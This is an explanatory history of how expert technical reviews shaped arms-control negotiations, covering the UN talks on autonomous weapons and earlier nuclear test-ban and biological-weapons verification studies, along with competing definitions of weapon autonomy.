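# Technical studies and the UN talks on autonomous weapons: how expert reviews shaped what negotiators thought possible

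## The weapons talks, the people in the room and the studies written for them

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) is the United Nations' name for weapons that can find and attack targets without a person directing each strike. States have never agreed on which weapons the name covers. Since 2014 they have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause needless suffering or to harm civilians indiscriminately. Most delegates are diplomats, lawyers and military officers, and few are engineers, so research institutes have written reviews to tell them what the technology is, what it can do and where it is heading.

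One of these reviews, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen 2017), came out in the week of 13 to 17 November 2017, when the CCW's new Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS first met. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies armaments and disarmament, published it and presented it to delegates at a side event during the meeting. Boulanin and Verbruggen, both SIPRI researchers, had gathered data on 381 military systems and concluded that autonomy in weapons was already a reality. In its launch announcement, SIPRI urged negotiators to "demystify" the technology and work out which parts of the debate were science fiction.

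SIPRI published a primer, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin 2016), eleven months before the study of the same title. The primer describes three years of informal meetings at which states meant different things by "autonomy", and several asked for help clarifying the concept and the engineering behind it. Boulanin offered the project as a "reality check".

### The convention and its consensus rule

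The CCW consists of a framework treaty with general provisions and five protocols with the rules on weapons. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and the unexploded munitions that wars leave behind. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' register, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, lists 128 states as parties to the convention. States join each protocol separately, and 111 have accepted the rules on blinding lasers and 99 those on unexploded munitions.

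Any member state may propose a further protocol on a new category of weapon, and many governments want one for LAWS. They have a precedent in the blinding laser protocol. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* notes that states adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used such a weapon in war.

The CCW works by consensus. A text passes only if no state objects, which in practice gives every state a veto. Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that most states at the November 2026 Review Conference wanted to "negotiate" a binding protocol, but by the last night Russia's objection had changed the verb to "elaborate". A study that persuades a hundred governments therefore changes nothing in the text if one government objects, whether it is unpersuaded or just finds it useful to say it is.

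Despite its name, a GGE is open to all CCW members, other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban, counted 86 countries at the first session. Her *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) also lists the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), the International Committee of the Red Cross, some three dozen campaigners and several academics. The chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, invited specialists to speak on panels about technology, military effects, and law and ethics, and people from SIPRI and UNIDIR sat on a closing panel on the Friday. Only states could submit working papers in 2017, so research institutes had to reach delegates through panels, side events and printed reports.

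The session almost did not take place that year. The CCW's president postponed the meeting planned for April and then cancelled it because member states had not paid their dues. Brazil, which owed most of the money and had paid nothing since 2010, settled its debt later in the year, and the group met for five days in November.

### From 2013 to 2026

The CCW's members first took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. They held three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and created the GGE at the convention's five-yearly Review Conference in December 2016. *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running record by the Geneva digital policy observatory Digital Watch, covers the group's work from then on. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies in full to these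 weapons. In 2021 it could not agree on any conclusions.

The members then gave the group a narrower task for 2024 and 2025: to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, by then the chair, collected the draft elements in a document that delegates call the rolling text. UNODA lists versions of it up to June 2026. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Review Conference ended that November without a mandate for a treaty and that the talks will go on until 2028.

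### Who writes the studies, and who pays

A technical mapping study surveys existing and emerging technology for policymakers and judges what is feasible, without building or testing anything. Boulanin and Verbruggen read the civilian and military literature, interviewed specialists, and recorded the type, purpose, users, development status and autonomous capabilities of each system in their dataset. This method relies on open sources, so it depends on what armies and manufacturers choose to reveal.

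Four bodies have produced most of the technical material for the LAWS talks: SIPRI, UNIDIR, the Red Cross and the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW). UNIDIR, the UN's research institute on disarmament, published a paper to frame the discussion as early as 2014. The Red Cross convened expert meetings in 2014 and 2016 and published their proceedings, though it also takes positions on what the law should be. iPRAW is a group of researchers from several countries. The German foreign ministry funded its work, and the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, a Berlin institute, coordinated it.

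Governments paid for much of this work. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded the SIPRI study, and three of the four also submitted working papers to the GGE session at which SIPRI launched it. None of the four was among the 22 states that by then wanted a ban, or the few that Wareham names as its firmest opponents. Germany and France were promoting a middle course, a non-binding political declaration and a code of conduct, which Switzerland supported. Boulanin and Verbruggen state that the views in the study are theirs alone, and nothing suggests that the sponsors dictated a finding. Still, the states that paid for this shared account of the technology had a stake in the talks and came from one part of the political range.

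The institutes have continued to work with negotiators. During the GGE's last session before the 2026 Review Conference, UNIDIR held breakfast workshops on four mornings, where delegates worked through realistic scenarios of LAWS in combat and the legal questions they raise.

### Four ways to shape a belief about what is possible

The writers of a mapping study can influence negotiators by supplying the vocabulary, choosing the examples, judging what is feasible and ordering the agenda.

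Definitions come first because they determine whether autonomous weapons already exist. Some states have defined autonomy so broadly that weapons from the 1980s qualify, and others so narrowly that no existing weapon does. Boulanin and Verbruggen proposed asking which tasks a machine performs without human input, instead of whether the weapon as a whole is autonomous. Under this approach, a drone that lands by itself but fires only on an operator's command is autonomous in landing but not in attack. This directs attention to what the Red Cross calls the critical functions, selecting and attacking targets.

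A study's choice of examples subtly shapes what readers think is typical. The Dutch peace organisation PAX, which campaigns on autonomous weapons, published a survey in the same month as SIPRI. PAX's *Where to draw the line* (2017) picks out loitering munitions, unmanned bombers and automated ground systems because they can select and attack targets with automated functions, and presents them as evidence of a trend. SIPRI's dataset also includes unarmed robots and systems that use autonomy only to navigate or to monitor their own condition. Both choices are defensible, but a delegate who read only the PAX paper would get a more alarming idea of what "autonomy in weapons" usually means than one who read only SIPRI's.

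Of the four kinds of influence, judgements of feasibility affect the diplomacy most directly. At the 2017 session the United States and the United Kingdom said it was "too early" for a ban, and Israel pointed to the "futuristic nature" of the weapons. Those are partly claims about engineering. A treaty can wait if nobody will be able to build a weapon for decades, but once armies own it, delegates have to discuss how they use it. Judgements of feasibility are also the only kind of influence that events can refute. A definition may prove unhelpful, whereas a claim that machines cannot do something by a certain date can be checked when that date arrives.

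Boulanin and Verbruggen ended their study with eight recommendations to the GGE, including dropping the focus on "full" autonomy, examining how autonomy changes human control, and using case studies. That same week the group chose its three subjects for 2018: how to characterize the weapons, how people and machines interact in their use, and what options states have for responding. The obvious overlap is weak evidence that the study shaped the agenda. Most states already wanted to discuss human control when they arrived, and few delegates can have read a study of more than a hundred pages between its launch and the Friday evening when they adopted their report. The 2016 primer had been available for longer and may have had more effect.

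### How a machine senses, decides and acts

Boulanin and Verbruggen define autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its environment. Every physical system that can do this combines three capabilities.

An autonomous weapon senses its surroundings with cameras, radar, microphones or heat detectors, and software interprets the data, usually by looking for patterns. The software finds these patterns mathematically, and its mistakes can look bizarre to a person. In one experiment that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite, researchers altered a picture of a lion in a way people could not see, and the software labelled it a library.

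A weapon decides in the limited sense that its control software turns interpreted data into a choice of action. The simplest software follows if-then rules. A landmine, the extreme case, detonates if the weight on it lies between two set values. More elaborate software holds a model of the world and a goal in numerical form, and compares possible actions by how well they serve the goal. The European air-to-air missile Meteor uses this method to find the quickest and most energy-efficient route to a predetermined target. Such software can handle situations its designers did not foresee, but only by working toward the goal they set.

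And it acts, through motors, wings, wheels or a warhead.

How hard this is to engineer depends on the task and the surroundings. Air and open water contain few obstacles and obey physics that engineers understand well, so machines could navigate there long before they could cross a city. Tasks with exact terms and measurable results, such as flying towards the source of a radio signal, are easier to program than tasks that call for judgement. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, calls for judgement when it forbids attacks that cause civilian harm out of proportion to their military advantage. Experts disagree about whether that rule could ever be put into a form a computer can use.

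### Hand-written rules and machine learning

Programmers can give a machine its abilities in two ways. With hand-written rules, they work out the solution themselves and write it down step by step. To tell a tank from a school bus, they might specify a height, an outline and a heat pattern. With machine learning, they show a program thousands of labelled pictures of tanks and buses, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, so nobody has to specify what a tank looks like.

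Machine learning works for problems too complicated to describe in rules, but it needs large amounts of suitable data, which armies often classify. The rule it learns is also hard for anyone to read, so engineers cannot be sure how the program will respond to something very different from its examples. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that, partly for this reason, machine learning for recognising targets had not got beyond experimental research.

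### Target recognition and loitering weapons

Automatic target recognition is software that identifies targets by comparing sensor data with stored or learned patterns. Engineers have used it since the 1970s. Traditional systems check what the sensor detects against a library of "signatures", such as a tank's shape and height, a missile's speed or radio emissions, or a submarine's sound. When several objects match, these systems rank them by preset criteria. They cannot add new signatures once the weapon is in use.

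As of 2017, target recognition software worked best on large military objects in good weather against an uncluttered background, and false detections rose sharply in worse conditions. Matching a target's signature also leaves out most of what a soldier has to consider under IHL. The software could not detect whether civilians were standing next to a tank. Sentry guns could recognise a human shape but could not distinguish a soldier from a civilian. One South Korean model, now retired, could recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, and Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of no other system that could.

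A loitering weapon is a munition that uses this software while circling an area until it finds a target, then dives on it. Israel developed one of the earliest, the Harpy, after its 1982 war in Lebanon, to destroy air defence radars. The Harpy flies to an area its crew chose in advance, searches with a seeker that detects radar emissions, and attacks a radar that fits its instructions. Loitering weapons that find no target usually destroy themselves. A later version of the Harpy can stay up for nine hours. Its crew decides where it may search, for how long and for what type of target, but no person selects the particular radar or the moment of the strike.

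Most loitering weapons in 2017 flew under remote control, but some could also operate autonomously. The Harop, a successor to the Harpy, can hunt radars alone or send pictures to an operator who can call off the attack until seconds before impact. Azerbaijan used it in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 against six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers, reportedly with an operator in control. The Harop therefore acts as an autonomous weapon only when its crew selects that mode, and a hardware inventory that lists its modes cannot show which one a crew used.

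## 1958 to 1996: technical reviews in the nuclear test ban and biological weapons talks

Governments were asking experts what a treaty could enforce long before the CCW took up autonomous weapons. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to assess whether secret nuclear tests could be detected. They agreed that a control network could do it, and on the basis of their report the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the first negotiations on a test ban. Within five months, new measurements had undermined the report's conclusion.

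### The Conference of Experts

By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric tests had made a test ban a popular cause. The United States wanted a working control system before any agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted the agreement first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Khrushchev had objected that experts could not solve a political problem (Barth 1998, *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*), but he gave way in May.

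The American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told reporters that his experts had "complete authority" and would need no political guidance, and he sent only junior diplomats with them. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, who never spoke in the formal sessions. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed many of the Western participants, write in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966) that he nevertheless played a crucial part in setting the Eastern position.

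Dulles's instructions did not specify the threshold, the smallest explosion that the system had to detect. No feasible network could detect every explosion, so someone had to decide how large a secret test the United States could tolerate. That depended on what a cheating country could learn from small explosions, which is a military and political question. Scientists urged the administration to pick a figure, but it left the choice to the delegation. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Dulles's view that a technically imperfect system might be enough if cheating carried an unacceptable risk for Moscow. This was sensible advice, but it did not give the scientists a threshold to design for.

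Instruments can pick up an explosion in the air or the sea by its sound waves, radio pulse or radioactive debris. A bomb buried deep enough leaves only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce, so the experts had to detect an event and then identify it. Before the conference, *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* reported to the US National Security Council that the existing American network could detect underground blasts of 10 kilotons or more with near certainty but could not identify them as nuclear. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

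The Western scientists relied on "first motion" to tell bombs from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing the ground in some directions and pulling it in others, so some stations record a first movement down. One clear downward first movement therefore identifies an earthquake, but an event with only upward ones could still be an explosion.

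The Soviet delegation, under the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, proposed 100 to 110 control posts. The Western scientists estimated that such a network would identify 5 per cent of 1-kiloton underground explosions, half of 5-kiloton explosions and 90 per cent of 20-kiloton explosions. Two Americans, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, then calculated that identifying 90 per cent of 1-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts. Fedorov made clear that his government would not accept that many. On 5 August Sir William Penney, the head of the British team, offered a network with about 170 land posts. Six days later both sides agreed to recommend a very similar network.

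N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* outlined the proposed network for newspaper readers that month. It would have 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten on ships, at least 1,000 kilometres apart. Each land post would have about ten seismometers and a staff of some thirty. The experts expected a good chance of detecting explosions down to 1 kiloton in the air and the ocean. Underground, they expected to identify about 90 per cent of continental earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton blast, leaving 20 to 100 unexplained events a year that inspectors could visit. At 1 kiloton they expected to identify only a small share. Five kilotons became the working threshold through a compromise over the number of posts. Washington had never decided that it could tolerate smaller secret tests.

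James Fisk, who led the American team, suggested a report that would set out the strengths and weaknesses of all three networks. Fedorov would accept only a report that recommended one. The single recommendation constrained the negotiators much more than a choice of three would have, and for three years they based their arguments on its figure of 170 to 180 posts. The British delegate was still proposing 180 in September 1960, according to the press report *Control Posts Considered*.

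On 21 August 1958 the experts announced that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, "with certain capabilities and limitations". The next day Eisenhower offered to negotiate on the basis of their report, and to stop American tests for a year from the start of talks if the Soviet Union also refrained from testing. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October.

### A forecast from one explosion

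The experts had based their underground estimates largely on a single test, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device that the United States had fired in Nevada in September 1957. The purpose was to see whether the fallout could be contained, and few instruments were in place. The Soviet scientists brought data from chemical explosions, but the experts used Rainier to set the scale. Seismologists knew how limited this evidence was. In June 1958 a US Senate subcommittee had published the replies of thirty-five earth scientists to a questionnaire, and the replies ranged from a confident yes to a refusal to generalise.

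Between 21 September and 30 October 1958, just before its moratorium began, the United States carried out another series of tests, Hardtack II. Jacobson and Stein count eight underground explosions in the series, and Barth counts seven. The most useful were Logan, at 5 kilotons, and Blanca, at 19 kilotons according to Jacobson and Stein or 22 according to Barth. Fisk told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

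Seismologists measure the strength of an event as a magnitude, on a logarithmic scale, by averaging readings from several stations. They had put Rainier at 4.25. It now emerged that the seven stations behind that figure gave unusually strong readings, and that the analysts had disregarded three stations at similar distances that recorded nothing. The corrected magnitude was 4.06. The change was well within the margin of error, but earthquakes become roughly ten times more common with each step down the scale. A bomb of a given size would therefore have to be distinguished from many more earthquakes.

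Hardtack II also showed that the first upward movement had to be three times as strong as the background noise for analysts to read it reliably. The experts had assumed that twice was enough. If noise covers that small first rise, an analyst sees only the fall that follows and mistakes the explosion for an earthquake.

James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed a panel under Lloyd Berkner, the president of a research consortium called Associated Universities, to see whether better equipment could repair the damage. Berkner's panel reported in March 1959. Its estimates, which Jacobson and Stein reproduce, give the number of continental earthquakes worldwide each year that the network could not tell from an explosion:

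| Basis of the estimate | 5 kilotons and above | 10 kilotons and above | 20 kilotons and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, August 1958 | 20–100 | no figure | no figure |
| Same network, with Hardtack II data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Network improved with existing technology | 300 | 40 | 15 |

The improvements included installing 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten and using features of the seismic waves other than first motion. The panel stressed how little data it had and asked for more than $52 million for two years of research. American seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year.

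These numbers mattered in Geneva because each unexplained earthquake was a possible reason to send foreign inspectors. In December 1958 the Western delegations had proposed inspecting every unidentified event of 5 kilotons or more. By the new American figures, that could have meant at least a hundred visits a year to the Soviet Union and China. Tsarapkin, by then the chief Soviet negotiator, replied that the talks had an agreed basis and that new information would always turn up. The negotiators had adopted four treaty articles in their first 28 meetings but adopted none in the next 43.

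### Latter's cavity

Edward Teller, director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, opposed a test ban. After the Conference of Experts he asked scientists there and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, to look for ways to evade detection by the proposed network. They thought of a porous container like an eggshell and an expandable one like a lung. Albert Latter, a RAND physicist and Richard's brother, came up with the idea that held up.

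In an ordinary underground test, engineers pack the bomb tightly into rock. The blast crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it permanently outwards, which sends out strong seismic waves. Latter calculated that if the bomb went off in the middle of a large empty chamber, the energy would spread through the whole space before it reached the walls, so the pressure on them would be much lower. If the pressure stayed too low to deform the rock permanently, the walls would spring back and only a weak wave would travel outwards. Seismologists call this decoupling.

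By March 1959 Latter estimated that a cavity could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300. A 10-kiloton bomb would produce the same signal as about 33 tons fired in solid rock. The chamber would have to be a sphere about 110 metres across and 900 metres underground.

The physicist Hans Bethe, who favoured a ban, had presented a paper at the 1958 conference that ruled out such muffling. He now accepted Latter's theory and put the factor at 700. The Berkner panel's published findings mention only a factor of "ten or more". Jacobson and Stein call this a grossly misleading understatement of what officials believed in private. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (a comprehensive test ban treaty), treat it as a less pessimistic judgement than Latter's. The government kept the theory secret until late 1959, partly to avoid teaching the Soviet Union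 how to cheat. For most of 1959, Americans argued in public about Hardtack II, while many of the sceptics were really worried about the cavity.

Latter's arithmetic was correct, but nobody had dug such a hole, let alone in secret. Chemical explosions in 1959 and 1960 confirmed the principle and pointed to a factor below 300. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for a shot of only 100 tons and expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun construction. The United States did not test the idea with a nuclear device until December 1966, when the figure of 300 had been used in the political argument for seven years. The test took place in a cavity that an earlier blast had left in a Mississippi salt dome, and it measured a factor of about 70.

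### Two readings of the same data

In November 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to a new meeting of experts, Technical Working Group II. The American scientists arrived believing that a full exchange of data would bring agreement. Barth found that every scientist who took a position sided with his own country, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable.

The central quarrel concerned the relation between an explosion's yield, Y, in kilotons, and its seismic magnitude, M. The two sides fitted different lines to the same few tests:

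- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The Americans expected a 1-kiloton explosion to have a magnitude of 3.65, while the Soviet scientists expected 4.2. The Americans estimated that about 25,000 earthquakes a year exceed 3.65. In their final report, the Soviet scientists estimated that 3,000 earthquakes a year are stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The 1958 conference had assumed 10,000.

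Much of the gap came from a choice about which stations to count. The Soviet scientists left out those between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the blast, in a "shadow zone" where the structure of the Earth's upper mantle weakens the waves, while the Americans insisted on using every reading. Richards and Zavales consider the Soviet objection to these stations substantive, unlike the complaint that the Americans had used the wrong seismographs. That complaint arose because the Russian and English texts of the 1958 report described the instruments differently and nobody had noticed. Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet scientists' conduct that they could not accept any finding that made detection look harder. Barth, who read the verbatim records, found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

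### How underground tests stayed out of the 1963 treaty

The working group broke up without a joint conclusion, and the diplomats went back to arguing over inspections. The United States wanted about twenty a year on Soviet territory, and by the winter of 1962–63 it had lowered that figure to between eight and ten. The Soviet Union offered three, and Khrushchev would go no higher. In August 1962 the United States and Britain had also proposed a shorter draft that banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect the others' tests from outside their territory. That draft became the treaty that the three powers signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It requires no control posts or inspections, and it allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's border.

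Seismology was one of several causes of this outcome. The US Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had opposed a separate test ban before anyone had seen the Hardtack II data. By 1963 the Senate would probably have rejected a full ban with any number of inspections that Moscow would accept. But Richards and Zavales judge that the perceived weakness of seismic methods did much to prevent a full ban. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

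That perception was wrong, and the corrections of 1959 misled negotiators as badly as the original report had. American estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes came from records made in 1932 and 1936. When researchers checked them against newer data in 1962, the estimate for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 fell from about 100 a year to 40. Carl Romney, the US Air Force seismologist who analysed the Hardtack II results, testified in 1959 that hundreds of earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China might be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton blast. By the early 1970s seismologists put that number at about zero.

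The main reason was a method that none of the experts had considered in 1958. For interior waves of the same strength, an explosion produces much weaker waves along the Earth's surface than an earthquake does, so analysts can tell the two apart by comparing surface and interior waves. First motion, on which the West had based its calculations, turned out to be very unreliable. Richards and Zavales conclude that the 170-post network, if built, would have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3, roughly ten times better than the United States was asking for in 1963. The experts of 1958 were right that a network could police a ban, but their reasons did not hold up, so they could not defend the conclusion when the new data arrived.

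### The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 to 1996

Sweden proposed the next review, and the Geneva disarmament conference set it up in 1976 as the Group of Scientific Experts. Most of its members were seismologists. Governments asked them to specify an international system for exchanging seismic data and to estimate what it could detect. The governments would decide for themselves whether that was good enough to verify a ban, a decision Dulles had left to Fisk's delegation.

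The group worked for twenty years, including long periods when nobody was negotiating a comprehensive ban, and it tested its designs in trials. In 1984, stations in 37 countries measured seismic signals for two months and sent one another the results over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications network. In a second trial, in 1991, stations exchanged full recordings of the waves, and four experimental data centres analysed them. Coordinating four centres proved cumbersome, so for the third trial, which began in January 1995, the group switched to a single centre that received continuous data from a core of stations and requested data from others when needed.

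The trials revealed practical faults that calculations would not have shown, and the group had time to correct them. In 1994 its planners expected about 20 arrays and 30 single stations to locate events down to magnitude 3 to 3.5 in much of Eurasia and North America. In 1959 Romney had estimated that the much denser Penney network would reliably detect events only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5. The group's design went almost directly into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, a total that happens to match the 170 proposed in 1958.

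The political opening for the treaty came in August 1993, when, as SIPRI recorded, the nuclear powers agreed to have the Conference on Disarmament negotiate a ban. The seismologists did not bring the treaty about, but their monitoring system already worked in trials, so the delegates did not have to begin by arguing over whether monitoring was feasible. The conference, like the CCW, decides by consensus, so the trials could not stop India from blocking the text in August 1996. The text's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September. The treaty has still not entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several have not.

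### VEREX and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. In September 1991 its members created a group of governmental experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group met four times between March 1992 and September 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth.

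The experts drew up a list of 21 measures. Some work from a distance, such as declarations, satellite surveillance and the monitoring of scientific publications. Others require a visit to the site, such as interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring by instruments. The experts assessed each measure against criteria that the member states had set in advance, including how much information it would yield, whether it could separate banned from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it would affect research and commercial secrets.

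The hardest task was telling banned work from permitted work. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a weapons programme can start from a tiny sample. A secret biological laboratory may also give off nothing that instruments can detect from outside, whereas an underground explosion always produces some seismic signal.

VEREX concluded by consensus that no single measure could verify the convention, but that some measures, especially in combination, could strengthen confidence that states were complying. It reached this conclusion through discussion, without running joint trials or assigning detection rates to the measures, although Britain and a few other governments ran practice inspections of their own. After VEREX dissolved, a special conference of the convention's members in 1994 passed the VEREX report to a new body, the Ad Hoc Group, which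 spent more than six years negotiating a legally binding protocol.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its delegation argued that the measures would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. VEREX's finding did little to counter these objections. Its members had agreed that the measures could be useful to varying degrees, but the states had never asked them how much confidence would be enough, so a government could accept the whole report and still consider the protocol worthless. Joint trials might have shown how often inspectors would miss a hidden programme or how much a company would have to reveal, but they would not have settled whether the United States was willing to open its biodefence laboratories to foreigners. That December the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate.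 The convention's members suspended their review conference for a year, and negotiations on the protocol never resumed.

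## 2012 to 2016: three kinds of definition and the first expert meetings

Diplomats had competing definitions of autonomous weapons when they took up the subject in May 2014. By contrast, the seismologists who met in Geneva in 1958 disagreed about how well a network could detect a nuclear explosion, but nobody needed to define an explosion.

Boulanin and Verbruggen, drawing on the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, sort the definitions into three kinds, based on how much a person still does, how sophisticated the machine is, or which tasks the machine takes over.

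### Defining by the person's role

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 21 November 2012) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The definition does not depend on how sophisticated the weapon is. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of the US Congress, points out that the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets.

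The directive has two related categories. A human-supervised autonomous weapon also picks its own targets, but an operator watches it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still perform many tasks itself, such as finding and ranking possible targets, choosing when to fire and steering itself to the selected target.

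These categories determine who has to approve a weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons go through ordinary procurement. So do supervised autonomous weapons, provided that they only defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and do not select people as targets. Unsupervised autonomous weapons also qualify if they use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. For any other autonomous weapon, two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before development starts and again before troops receive it. The directive therefore does not ban any of these weapons. It lists mines as an exception, although they go off without anyone selecting the victim.

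Two days before the directive appeared, Human Rights Watch, which later coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published a report with a Harvard law clinic making the case for a ban. The report classified weapons by whether a person is in, on or out of a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only on command. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it needs no human input. Human Rights Watch called a weapon "fully autonomous" if the human was out of the loop, or was on the loop but supervised so little that they were effectively out of it.

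This kind of definition does not need revising each time software improves, because it concerns what people do. It also keeps attention on the commanders and operators who are accountable for an attack. The Pentagon replaced the directive in January 2023 and kept the core of the definition, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted.

The weakness of defining autonomy by a person's place in the loop is that the person can be present without deciding anything. Someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, is in the loop. UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) used this example, from the British campaign group Article 36, to question whether the loop was a useful distinction. Human Rights Watch's clause about limited supervision deals with part of the problem but does not specify how many seconds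 an operator needs for supervision to count.

As with the Harop, the hardware alone does not settle a weapon's category, which can also depend on the orders its users follow. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), the American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive said an operator still makes the final call on each attack. If so, the drone could work as an autonomous weapon, but its users run it as a semi-autonomous one.

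### Defining by the machine's sophistication

British doctrine required much more of an autonomous system, which had to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It would perceive its surroundings and choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight, and its individual actions might be unpredictable even if its general behaviour was predictable. The doctrine classed a system that followed preset rules with predictable results as automated.

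British officials also promised, at an expert meeting in March 2014, that the operation of their weapons would always be under human control and that Britain would not permit "autonomous release of weapons". For automated weapons already in service, they said, that control could consist of a person setting the weapon's parameters beforehand. Britain could therefore renounce autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it had.

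The best argument for the British threshold is that it excludes existing weapons. Guns that shoot down incoming missiles have followed fixed rules for decades and have caused little controversy. People worry more about a machine that works out its own way of reaching a goal and may do something its users did not expect. A ban on such machines would let navies keep their missile-defence guns, so governments that rely on those guns would have less reason to refuse it. The definition also matches what many people mean by "autonomous weapon". Some participants at the March 2014 meeting wanted to discuss only future "fully autonomous" systems.

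Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, answered that the British definition described something unlikely to exist for a long time, if ever. He told Army Technology, a trade publication, that the ministry was using the everyday sense of "autonomous", which has to do with free will. Roboticists use the word for any robot that has sensors and is controlled only by a computer program. A ban based on the British wording would not apply to any weapon that armies were buying, because nobody was making the machine it described.

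British usage was also inconsistent. UNIDIR noted that in 2003 the Royal Air Force had described its Brimstone anti-tank missile as "fully autonomous". The missile finds its target with its own radar after launch, but it does not understand intent.

The difference between automated and autonomous weapons is also hard to measure. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that experts disagree about where it lies. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that both select and attack targets within limits that people have programmed, and differ only in how much freedom those limits leave.

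In April 2018 a House of Lords committee called the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries and gave the government eight months to change it, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*. The Ministry of Defence replied that the CCW's experts had not yet agreed on a definition, as Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence* records, but the British definition itself made the talks harder. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) found some new flexibility in a ministry paper that summer, and British officials later adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". China proposed a definition with a similarly high threshold in 2018.

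Sharkey's "if ever" looks more doubtful now. Just Security reported that by July 2026 the company Scale AI was promoting military AI that would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, and that it was unclear where this would fall in the Pentagon's categories. Such AI is closer to following "higher level intent" than any weapon of 2012 was. A treaty with the British threshold would still not cover the simpler weapons that already choose their own targets.

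### Defining by the task

In 2011 the ICRC also used a sophistication test, describing an autonomous weapon as one that could learn or adapt to changing circumstances. It wrote that a truly autonomous weapon would need artificial intelligence capable of applying IHL. By March 2014 it had dropped this test. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the report of its first expert meeting, covers any weapon that can independently select and attack targets, and calls acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions".

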